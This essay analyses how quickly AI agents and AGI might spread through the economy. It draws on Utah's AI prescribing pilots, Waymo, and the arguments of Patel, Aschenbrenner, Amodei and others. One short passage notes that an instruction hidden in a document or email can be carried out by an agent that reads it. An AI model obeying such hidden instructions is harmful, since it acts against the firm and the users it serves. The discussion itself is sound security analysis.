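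Narayanan and Kokotajlo may disagree less about technology than about what the American and Chinese governments want. Narayanan seems to assume that each government would rather keep its rules as long as the other does, in which case they need only enough trust to leave the rules in place. Kokotajlo seems to assume that each would rather race whatever the other does. In that case, American public opposition to racing would give China the lead, and voters might not accept that for long. Neither offered much evidence about China.

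Narayanan is right that people could refuse, but this does not show that they will, and elections are hard to predict even a year ahead. Kokotajlo's argument does not account for testing that depends on human bodies. A president can waive permission and may override opposition, but cannot waive that testing. A new heart drug needs a clinical trial even in wartime, while a robot factory in the desert never does, so his scenario suits manufacturing much better than medicine.

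### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has been running something like a very small special zone, without a war or a race with China. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of AI Policy that can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces it agrees. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) introduced the first medical pilot on 6 January 2026. The pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, it initially covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract.

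In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI write new prescriptions. Nolla Health's system treats mild and moderate acne in adults and can prescribe only approved creams and other topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that prices start at $4.99 a month. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how the supervision loosens.

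| Stage | Patients | What a doctor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Prescriptions already issued, every day |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions already issued, every week |

A pilot must qualify for each stage. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets a general standard for letting the AI work without advance review: doctors must agree with at least 95 per cent of its prescriptions, and it must have missed none of the cases that it is supposed to hand to a person.

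The same document allows a rough estimate of how long permission takes. A pilot lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. Doctronic's pilot formally began in October 2025, so it can run until October 2028 at the latest. By then the state would have to change the permanent rule or let the old one return. That deadline falls about four and a half years after the office opened, which is slow for repeat prescriptions but much less than 30 years.

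But Utah is an unusually willing state, and each agreement covers one company and one narrow set of tasks. Utah can waive only its own rules, and federal law is unsettled. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device and need the FDA's approval.

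Few people have used the service so far. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, or about 60 a week, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to figures obtained by local journalists and cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). It is hard to attribute so few requests to regulation, since a renewal costs $4 and the service covers common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma.

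Low demand can also prolong supervision. The contract originally let Doctronic apply to move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. The state later changed this to 250 within each group of medicines. If only the renewals completed by the AI count, at most two groups could have reached 250 by September.

The pilot also drew the kind of fight Cowen expects, though doctors started it rather than worried parents. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that a doctor was still checking every renewal, reminded the board that its role was advisory, and complained in a footnote that the letter had sidestepped the law on open meetings. The advocacy group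 Public Citizen also objected, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that doctors' review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The board did not stop the pilot, but it has since gained influence by setting up a working group that meets the Office of AI Policy to discuss new proposals.

The doctors had reasons beyond protecting their profession. Doctronic reports 97 per cent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events, and the state's five-month results, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, also showed agreement in most cases. But reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI. Some drugs on the list need regular blood tests, and researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can access the results.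 If it can't, the problem is its connection to medical records, which neither looser rules nor a more capable model would fix.

### Driverless cars in California

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has got much further. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In August 2023, California's regulators let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. So the technology took about 11 years, and permission in the stricter state took at most another three. Regulators were responsible for only part of that extra time, because San Francisco is also harder to drive in than Phoenix.

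Testing self-driving cars took much of the remaining time. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. By the same calculation as for rare side effects, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars had a lower death rate. Waymo's latest analysis covers just over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

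On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there had been no collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, although the order applied only in California. The cars kept running on city streets.

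The state imposed the ban over a specific fault, which Waymo thought serious enough to stop in places where no one had ordered it to. Waymo's good average safety record was built up largely on city streets and does not show that the cars can handle a closed freeway, so it goes too far to read the ban as a regulator holding back a product that is safer than the alternative. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). How long the freeway ban lasts therefore depends at least as much on Waymo's engineers as on California's officials.

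## The comparison between an AI agent and a newly hired person

A firm needs nobody's permission to give most office jobs to an AI agent. Patel thinks real AGI would spread through such jobs very quickly, because firms already know how to take in a stranger. This is the main argument for thinking that capable agents would avoid the adoption lag, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Firms hire and train people all the time, and they don't redesign themselves for each new employee.
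2. An AGI could do whatever a skilled newcomer does to fit in.
3. It would also read the firm's files in minutes, share what its copies learn, and carry none of the risk of a bad hire.
4. So it would spread through the economy faster than human labour does.

The second premise comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes in his December 2025 essay. When people say that new technologies take a long time to integrate into the economy, Byrnes asks how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" do so immediately. He says AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

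Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, complains that economists class AGI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, when it would behave more like labour. But his demanding definition of AGI includes founding and running companies, doing research, learning new skills and operating an unfamiliar robot after very little practice. That definition makes it almost automatically true that AGI would behave more like labour, and the argument does not apply to systems that fall short of the definition.

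Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever meet his definition. In *Foom & Doom 1*, also from 2025, he guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away and will need a different kind of algorithm. He says economists assume that people will have to adapt AI to each new line of work, while most researchers who expect AGI from language models assume that other AIs will do the adapting. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to adapt it, because AGI will be able to learn the work itself, just as eight billion people with roughly the same brain design can each learn a trade.

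In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* he gives the example of running a restaurant. Someone who thinks in terms of language models would collect emails and files from many successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. No human owner has done either. One commenter saw no important difference, since both routes end with an AI that can run a restaurant. But the difference matters for the adoption lag, because gathering the data for each trade can be slow and expensive, and sometimes the data doesn't exist.

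### How fast hiring could spread an agent

Patel doesn't estimate how quickly agents would spread through hiring, but a rough calculation is possible. If 20 per cent of office jobs fall vacant each year and firms give every vacancy to an agent, agents would hold 67 per cent of the jobs after five years (1 − 0.8^5) and 89 per cent after ten. Their share would go from 10 to 90 per cent in about ten years, compared with 31 years for the electric motor, without any firm having to dismiss anyone. Hospitals and universities also fill vacancies every year, so the comparison challenges Cowen's 30-year estimate for the slow half of the economy.

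The hiring comparison is better evidence that AI agents could replace workers quickly than that they could make the economy grow quickly. An agent that fills a vacancy takes over a job that the firm has already designed, under a manager who knows what the job involves, and the firm then does much the same work for less money. Explosive growth would require far more workers than there are vacancies, and a firm that took on ten newcomers for every existing employee would have to reorganise. Many agents would also have to start new firms, as Byrnes's entrepreneurial immigrants do.

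### Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument 18 months before Patel's essay. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), he projected that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would grow by another factor of a thousand to a million by 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for giving a chatbot things like long-term memory, tools and time to think. Together, he expected, these gains would produce something that looked a lot like a drop-in remote worker.

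He explained the economic side in an interview that Patel published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner* in June 2024. Weaker models could already be very useful, he said, but it takes "a lot of schlep", or tedious effort, to fit them into a business. He called this a very Cowen-like view. But he expected much better systems to arrive before most firms had made the effort. Employees could talk to these systems on Slack or Zoom, ask for a first draft and give feedback, as they would with any colleague. The economic impact would then come in a jump, which he called a "sonic boom".

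The table shows where the jump comes from, using the example of a firm with ten employees who each earn $80,000 and a model that can do 90 per cent of each job. It ignores the cost of the AI and anything useful that employees do with the time they save.

| | People still needed | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent model, firm unchanged | 10 | $0 |
| 90 per cent model, firm combines the leftover work into one job | 1 | $720,000 |
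| Drop-in worker, firm unchanged | 0 | $800,000 |

A firm that never reorganises goes from saving nothing to saving $800,000 when the drop-in worker arrives. A firm that had already reorganised saves only another $80,000. So savings increase most at the firms that are worst at adapting, which are the firms Cowen's argument for a long lag depends on.

Aschenbrenner's forecast also gives firms a reason to put off reorganising. If a redesign costs $1 million and saves $600,000 a year, it takes 20 months to pay for itself. A manager who expects a drop-in worker in 12 months should wait. Slow adoption could therefore reflect confidence in AI, though probably few managers share Aschenbrenner's timeline enough to reason this way.

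Patel was already doubtful in 2024. He asked where AI companies would find the data to teach a model to follow a Zoom call, or to work out from Slack messages what a project was about. Aschenbrenner answered that models mainly had to learn to think for longer, and guessed that this would take six months to three years. OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, about three months later, so he was right about that part and if anything too cautious. Longer thinking did not by itself produce a drop-in worker, but Aschenbrenner's dates for that were 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

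### Patel's two conclusions

In his essay, Patel uses the hiring argument to claim that if a system were AGI, firms would adopt it very quickly. He draws two conclusions from this. The first is that AGI will have a sudden and very large impact when it arrives. The second is that today's models are not AGI, since firms have not adopted them this quickly outside coding, and that people who blame slow adoption are making excuses for the models. He supports the second conclusion by comparing AI companies' revenue with the wages of knowledge workers.

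Because he accepts the conditional, Patel is more optimistic than Cowen about the effects of AGI and more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner about when it will come. In the essay's subtitle, in a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He expected AGI "in the next decade or two". His argument for both conclusions depends on the conditional.

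How much slow adoption proves depends on how firmly one believes that real AGI would be adopted quickly. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that today's models are AGI, and a 95 per cent chance of slow adoption if they are not. If, like Patel, this person thinks slow adoption of real AGI is unlikely, say 10 per cent, then seeing slow adoption should lower their probability that the models are AGI from 50 to about 10 per cent. Someone closer to Narayanan might put the chance of slow adoption of real AGI at 90 per cent, and should then move only from 50 to about 49 per cent.

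Even if the conditional is true, Patel's conclusion is too strong. Slow adoption would show that today's models are not AGI, but not that firms already get most of what they can out of them. A model can fall well short of a human colleague and still be useful to many firms that have not worked out how to use it, so missing capabilities and an adoption lag can exist together. Aschenbrenner made this point about GPT-4. When a model is useful only after a firm changes its workflow, he attributes the slow adoption to the work of integration, while Patel attributes it to the model.

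The conditional doesn't imply a date for AGI either, so Patel needs other evidence for his estimate of a decade or two. Some of his evidence is that AI companies pay for training environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this would be pointless if a model that could learn on the job were close, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once, before release, but thinks this can't cover skills specific to one company.

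Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are worth employing, which is that nobody has to build a new training process for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task.

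Some people expect AI to overcome this by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers discover how to learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He compares the idea to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume.

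### Whether immigrants integrate at once

There is good evidence that skilled immigrants quickly become useful to the firms that hire them. The United States gives out many of its H-1B skilled-worker visas by lottery, so researchers can compare firms that won with similar firms that lost. Conversable Economist's *Measuring Benefits of High Skilled Immigration* (2025) quotes a finding that the winners produced 27 per cent more and employed no fewer Americans. Between 1990 and 2010, a rise of one percentage point in foreign technology workers' share of a city's workforce came with wage increases there of 7 to 8 per cent for graduates and 3 to 4 per cent for people who had not been to college.

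The lottery is a fair test of what an extra skilled worker adds, but a weaker test of how easily firms take in newcomers, because a firm enters only after it has chosen a person and has a job ready. The 27 per cent figure therefore applies only to firms that already knew what they would do with a foreign engineer.

Return migration makes immigrants look more adaptable than they are. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*, a summary of research by the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that a significant share of international migrants go home within five years. Some leave because a visa or project has ended, but others presumably leave because things went badly, and a survey of immigrants still in the country misses them. Researchers can avoid this bias by following the same people over time. The economic historian Leah Boustan explained on Capitalisn't's *Shattering Immigration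 Myths* that better data now make this possible.

Immigrants also need permission to come. AEI's *More Skilled Immigrants for More Economic Growth* criticises the American visa system for its inflexible caps, arbitrary distribution and burdensome bureaucracy. Doctors who move to the United States have often had to repeat years of hospital training before practising alone, however experienced they were. So "immediately" is true of a programmer who already has a visa, but not of a surgeon. Governments don't limit the number of AI agents working in their countries the way they limit foreign engineers, but they could, and the professions that make foreign doctors wait are likely to do the same to AI.

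### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and organisations at the Wharton School, has replied to the hiring argument by saying that much of what makes firms work is unwritten and closed to newcomers. A manual might list the finance department as the approver of purchases, but in practice a request goes through only if a certain engineer has agreed to it over lunch. An agent could not learn this even by reading every file in the firm.

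Patel's comparison already contains an answer, since every employee was once a newcomer. People learn the unwritten rules by asking, watching and making mistakes, and an AGI could do that too. An agent even has an advantage, because its copies could share what it learned. A firm of 10,000 people that replaces a fifth of them every year has to teach its habits to 2,000 newcomers a year, but it would have to teach them to an agent only once.

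Mollick's point is stronger if colleagues treat an agent differently from a person. Employees help a newcomer partly because they expect help in return, and because the newcomer usually replaces somebody who has left. They may be less willing to explain how things really work to a system that could replace them. Even so, people take months or perhaps a couple of years to learn how an organisation works. That is a reason to doubt that agents would fit in immediately, but it doesn't come close to justifying a lag of 30 years.

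Mollick has also written in The Economist that firms are domesticating AI before it can do its best work. Microsoft's *AI at Work* summarises him as blaming IT governance, risk-averse procedures and the urge to fit AI into existing structures. Microsoft sells AI to these firms, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation to one based on the models' shortcomings. Fitting AI into existing structures wastes a tool that needs new ones, but the appeal of a drop-in worker is that it would fit the structures firms already have.

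Experience inside companies suggests that current agents still take a lot of work to fit into a business. Willison (2026) quotes Will Larson, who wrote about AI adoption at the financial company Imprint. Larson thinks adoption takes knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools and attention to old-fashioned IT issues. In a young company one or two people may have all of these, but in a large one three departments have to work together. A large company faces fewer of these obstacles when it hires an accountant, because the accountant already knows how to use a computer.

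### Files, blame and trust

Patel's claim that an agent could read a firm's files in minutes assumes that the firm would let it. "Your entire Slack and Drive" would include salaries, disciplinary records and clients' secrets, and no sensible firm shows all of these to a new employee on the first day. New employees usually start with limited access and get more as people come to trust them. An agent restricted in the same way would lose much of its advantage in speed, so to keep that advantage the firm would have to trust the agent more than it would trust a new employee.

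AI agents also have a security problem that affects people less. Someone can hide an instruction in a document or email, and an agent that reads it may carry it out. People fall for fraudulent emails too, but they read far fewer documents, and one employee's mistake doesn't make every other employee repeat it.

Confidentiality also limits how much copies can share what they learn. Patel stresses that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, so some of what an agent learns at one law firm would be useless at another. The first firm would want to keep much of the rest from its competitors. Copies could therefore share a great deal within a large firm but less between firms. General skills, such as how to run an audit, would spread more easily. But Patel expects diminishing returns even there, since the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a lot from their work and the millionth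 would rarely see anything new.

The claim about hiring risk is based on the lemons market, an idea from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers distrust all of them. Employers are also unsure about applicants, and a bad hire is costly. Patel argues that a firm that had vetted one copy of a model could start as many more copies as it wanted.

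He is right that this removes the differences between one applicant and the next, but it also makes a mistake in the vetting much more serious. If 5 per cent of a firm's 1,000 new employees cannot handle a certain kind of complaint, the firm has 50 weak spots, but if the model cannot handle it, all 1,000 copies have the same weakness. The vetting is also difficult. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations, which hundreds of experts helped to prepare. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. Relying on the score would be like hiring people on their exam results. AI companies also release new models every few months, so the firm has to keep repeating its tests.

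Employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, and courts can treat software in much the same way. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement fare, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A larger difference between agents and employees is that employees have a reason to be careful, because they can lose a job, a licence or their freedom. A firm cannot threaten an agent with any of these, so it has to rely on checking the work.

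Checking an agent's work takes people's time. If an agent writes 100 reports a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the firm needs nearly 17 hours of checking a day, or more than two full-time employees. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper described by MIT Sloan (2026), argues that agents' output grows faster than people's capacity to verify it, so firms risk releasing work that nobody has vetted. It adds that firms that automate entry-level jobs may later lack enough experts to do the checking. Firms also check new employees' work, but they gradually stop. They could do the same with an agent that had a good record, provided its behavior didn't change.

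### Useful without being AGI

The argument also tends to treat an agent as either a full colleague or something of little use. In November 2025, Mollick described something in between (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was debating statistical methods with an agent that had built its own research environment, and he wrote that chatbots were giving way to a "digital coworker". He added that Google's Gemini 3 still needed a manager to guide and check it, but that people were moving from fixing AI's mistakes to directing its work.

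The hiring comparison only partly fits an agent like this, which is useful but not AGI. It resembles a capable junior employee who never stops needing supervision. A firm can take on only as many of these agents as its managers can direct, and managers have to learn how to direct them. Cowen and Narayanan are therefore right to expect a lag from training and reorganisation for such agents, even if Patel is right that a true AGI would face much less of one.

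Patel suggests another reason why intermediate systems might have modest effects. People differ enormously in how much they contribute to knowledge work, and the best contribute a disproportionate share, whereas all copies of a model are about equally good. Comparing a model with the average person therefore overstates its value. But he thinks the impact could be explosive once models match the best people. This could also produce the jump Aschenbrenner describes, but because of the quality of the agents' work rather than how easily firms can integrate them.

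### Learning on the job in 2026

In his essay, Patel argues that the main capability AI lacks is on-the-job learning. He predicted that AI companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. But he thought human-level on-the-job learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

Agents have gained part of this ability without any change in how the underlying models learn. An agent can search a firm's documents, write notes about the corrections it receives, and read them before its next task. The firm can give the same notes to all its other agents at once. Notes work well for facts, such as which client wants invoices in euros, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling a macrophage from something that only looks like one on a particular laboratory's slides.

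AI models mostly still don't learn from their work. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes a 2026 announcement by Noeri, a start-up trying to change this. The company describes most AI as "trained once and then frozen". It reports that learning after deployment can unlock new capabilities, and that a model can act as its own teacher and solve hard problems in far fewer attempts. Noeri has a product to promote, but its description of the problem is close to Patel's.

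Miessler, in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, argues that the missing part has already arrived. He is 85 per cent sure that Claude Tag, an Anthropic product, meets what he considers the best definition of AGI, because a firm can install it and treat it like a knowledge worker. He had always expected this to come from a new product rather than a new model. If he is right, Claude Tag is a counterexample to Patel's argument, since the models would already have been capable enough and lacked only a convenient way for firms to use them. But the post is a first impression, and it would take months of work in ordinary firms to show whether the agent learns a job as a person does.

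Byrnes and Patel have very different expectations about the remaining progress. Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years or less, probably before anyone had deployed it, so there would be no gradual adoption to observe beforehand. He also expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, rather than become autonomous researchers. That is hard to reconcile with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Patel expects companies to improve continual learning step by step and to copy one another's advances. Firms could then hand over a few kinds of jobs at a time, starting with those that require the least learning, and the jump that Aschenbrenner predicted would be spread over several years.

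## Dario Amodei's case for fast but not instant adoption

Amodei expects powerful AI sooner than Patel does, but expects it to take longer to pay off. When Patel interviewed him in February 2026, he gave roughly even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away. He thought large revenue might follow a year or two later, or five years later at most. He was describing a much shorter delay than most people who cite slow adoption, who use it to argue that the transformation is decades off. He also had to decide how many billions of dollars Anthropic should bet on how long the delay would last.

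### Two exponentials

Amodei expects one fast exponential in what AI models can do and a second, "downstream of that", in their spread through the economy. The second follows the first because a firm can adopt a capability only once it exists, and then has to buy it, secure it and connect it to old software. He places this view between two positions he rejects, both of which he caricatured. In one, AI starts improving itself and almost immediately builds structures around the sun. In the other, AI takes forever to spread, so better models hardly matter.

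Amodei's main evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026, because GDP "is only so large".

Tenfold growth a year corresponds to a k of about 2.3 in the logistic formula. At that rate, adoption would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in less than two years, about 16 times as fast as electric motors spread through American factories. But one company's revenue is a poor measure of adoption, because it also rises when the models improve or customers switch from a rival. Revenue of $10 billion is also only 0.02 per cent of the $50 trillion or more that Patel says people earn in wages. The figures show that eager customers arrived quickly, which people who expect a long lag don't deny.

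| What Amodei forecast in February 2026 | His estimate |
|---|---|
| A "country of geniuses" within ten years | 90 per cent likely |
| The same within one to three years | About 50 per cent likely |
| AI that does all of a software engineer's job | One or two years |
| Time from the geniuses to trillions in revenue | One or two years, at most five |
| Trillions of dollars in AI revenue | Before 2030 |
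| Extra time for robotics | Another year or two |
| Eventual economic growth | 10 to 20 per cent a year |

Amodei attributed half of the remaining 10 per cent to possible disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the interview he put the ten-year figure at 95 or 99 per cent, so these numbers are rough.

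Amodei's record suggests that he is better at forecasting capabilities than their effects. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years, AI systems would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel later agreed that this had come true, but said he had assumed such a system would also automate much of white-collar work. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He now says this happened at Anthropic and some of its customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the interview on his blog, thinks the prediction was plainly wrong and that Amodei overestimated how fast coding tools would spread.

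### What the one or two years measure

Amodei's lag ends when AI brings in trillions of dollars. If that means $2 trillion, it is about 4 per cent of the world's wages. Customers could spend that much on AI while most hospitals and schools stayed as they are. Cowen's 30 years end much later, when organisations that use AI well have replaced those that don't. Amodei's forecast for revenue and Cowen's for hospitals could therefore both be right.

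Amodei expects growth far above Cowen's forecast, but he gave Patel no date for it. He worried that Silicon Valley and places connected to it might grow by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew little faster than it does now. He treats medicine separately, describing the arrival of the geniuses as only the "starting gun" for curing diseases. He meant his vaccine examples to show how much has to happen after that.

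### How a large company adopts a coding agent

Amodei's best example of the lag is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. A developer can install it and start work immediately, so one might expect developers everywhere to adopt it at the same speed. In a large company, though, several other people have to act first. Put in order, the steps Amodei described go roughly like this:

1. The legal department reviews the purchase.
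2. Security and compliance staff approve the product.
3. Senior executives, who may know little about AI, decide whether to spend perhaps $50 million on it.
4. They explain what it is and why it helps to managers two levels below them.
5. The company plans a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers and gives each of them access.
6. Engineers change security permissions and rewrite old programs, such as one that checks code before release, so that the agent can work with them.

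If both figures describe the same company, the agent costs about $17,000 per developer, so executives understandably want an explanation first. At a young start-up, one founder may handle legal matters, control the budget and be one of three developers, and can finish the whole list in an afternoon. Amodei said that start-ups and keen individual developers adopt a new product many months before a large company that sells food. Even so, he said that big banks and drug companies are buying Claude Code much faster than they usually buy technology, and that many of them take shortcuts in procurement.

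He thinks this would remain true of much better AI. A country of geniuses would still not be "an infinitely compelling product", though it might be compelling enough for revenue to grow three- to tenfold a year from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Only the last of these steps changes how the company works, and only slightly. The rest involve buying and distributing the agent, which Narayanan and Kapoor would class as early adoption. Anthropic charges by usage, so it earns money as soon as the developers start using the agent, without waiting for the decades of adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to follow. This is probably the main reason Amodei expects a much shorter lag than they do.

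### Whether the lag is an excuse

When Patel put his charge to Amodei and backed it with the hiring comparison, Amodei answered that the lag is real and that the models' limitations are not its only cause. Claude Code is evidence for this, because the start-up and the food company can buy the same product, so the model can't be what makes the food company months slower to adopt it.

But a lag of months is short, and Patel was willing to accept "a slight slowdown". He objected to the idea that the capabilities already exist and only slow adoption hides them. Amodei does not hold that view either. He said today's models are not AGI, and that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed. Mowshowitz is less sure they would, since a company might keep such a system to itself.

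Amodei also said that adoption was held back because models were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer, although their scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15 per cent to 65–70 per cent in 15 months. Patel said that in his own business he still paid people to pick the best clips from a transcript, because a model did the job at about a seven out of ten and he couldn't coach it to do better. Amodei expected that in one to three years AI would match an editor with six months' experience. He thought companies might well solve continual learning within a year or two, but that AI could earn trillions without it, because a model can already take in about a million words of background before it starts a task.

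Mowshowitz sides firmly with Amodei on the charge itself. He thinks the hard part of selling Claude Code is persuading people to try it, and that most users take advantage of only a small part of what models can do. He suggests imagining that AI companies never released another frontier model. If Patel were right, the effects of AI should then level off fairly soon, but Mowshowitz thinks that with ten years to adapt, firms would automate most of the tasks in today's computer-based office jobs.

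This is a good way to separate slow adoption from missing capability, although nobody can run the experiment. It supports Amodei's general point more than his timetable. Ten years is about half the couple of decades Narayanan expects, but five to ten times Amodei's one or two years.

### How much computing to buy

It takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so in early 2026 Amodei had to choose how much computing Anthropic would have in 2027. Revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year, and the right choice depended on how fast it would grow.

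| Growth | Start of 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Fivefold a year | $10 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion |

Suppose the company counts on the scenario in the first row and commits to $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027. If the scenario in the second row happens instead, it will owe four times what it earns. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt even with $800 billion of revenue. The commitment would also last for years, so he put the size of the bet at $5 trillion.

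Being sure of the technology would not remove this risk. Suppose a chief executive knows that the geniuses will arrive at the end of 2027 and has signed the $1 trillion contract. Revenue is $250 billion a year on that date and then rises at a steady percentage rate to $1 trillion. If the rise takes one year, the company falls about $460 billion short along the way. The shortfall is about $920 billion if the rise takes two years and $2.3 trillion if it takes five. Amodei's own range for the lag is one to five years, and few lenders would cover the difference in shortfall.

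Mowshowitz objects that an AI company in trouble could resell its computing capacity. That would work if its customers had gone to a rival, since the rival would need the capacity. But Amodei is worried about slow adoption, and if customers everywhere were slow to adopt AI, every AI company would be trying to sell at once, so reselling would work badly.

A smaller shortfall in demand caused by slow adoption can speed research up for a year, before the lost revenue leaves less money for the next data centre. In a simplified example, Amodei supposed that a company spends $100 billion a year on computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only $90 billion of service, they use $30 billion of computing. The company then loses $10 billion, but its researchers get $70 billion of computing instead of $50 billion.

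### Whether the caution gives him away

Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with Amodei's timelines. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run a real country of geniuses. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies, and also do AI research. He suggested that Amodei's outlook was that of someone who thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei replied that this was "just not my view".

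Amodei never really answered the point about geniuses starting companies. He said that the gains from research diminish as spending grows, and asked whether $1 trillion a year would buy much more progress than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending the trillion. Amodei then fell back on timing, saying that if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, a company that had bet on the earlier date would be bankrupt before they could help. That risk comes from uncertainty about the technology rather than about customers, so he can't attribute all of his caution to the adoption lag.

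Still, Amodei could be this cautious without privately expecting a longer timeline. He had given only even odds that the geniuses would arrive in one to three years. A company that staked everything on that timeline would fail about half the time, even if every customer adopted the geniuses on the first day.

Two months earlier, at the DealBook Summit, Amodei had also said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Such a company would expect to have too little computing about nine times out of ten. Its purchases therefore reflect how badly Amodei thinks things could plausibly go, while Patel was treating them as a sign of what Amodei thinks is most likely.

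Amodei also replied that the industry is already building for short timelines. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that this figure was tripling each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Some of his competitors were spending more freely than Anthropic. Fortune compared Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American data centres with the $200 billion Amazon planned to spend in 2026 alone, though Amazon has a large existing business to support it if AI revenue comes late.

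Mowshowitz is not fully persuaded. He thinks Amodei sounds more confident than Anthropic's spending implies, and that the company either lacks the conviction to risk everything or could not find anyone to finance the attempt. He also complains that the effects Amodei predicts from AI have always been far too small for the abilities he expects it to have. The second complaint is stronger because it doesn't depend on interpreting Anthropic's spending. If AI systems become as able as Amodei describes, they should be able to do a lot to reduce procurement delays.

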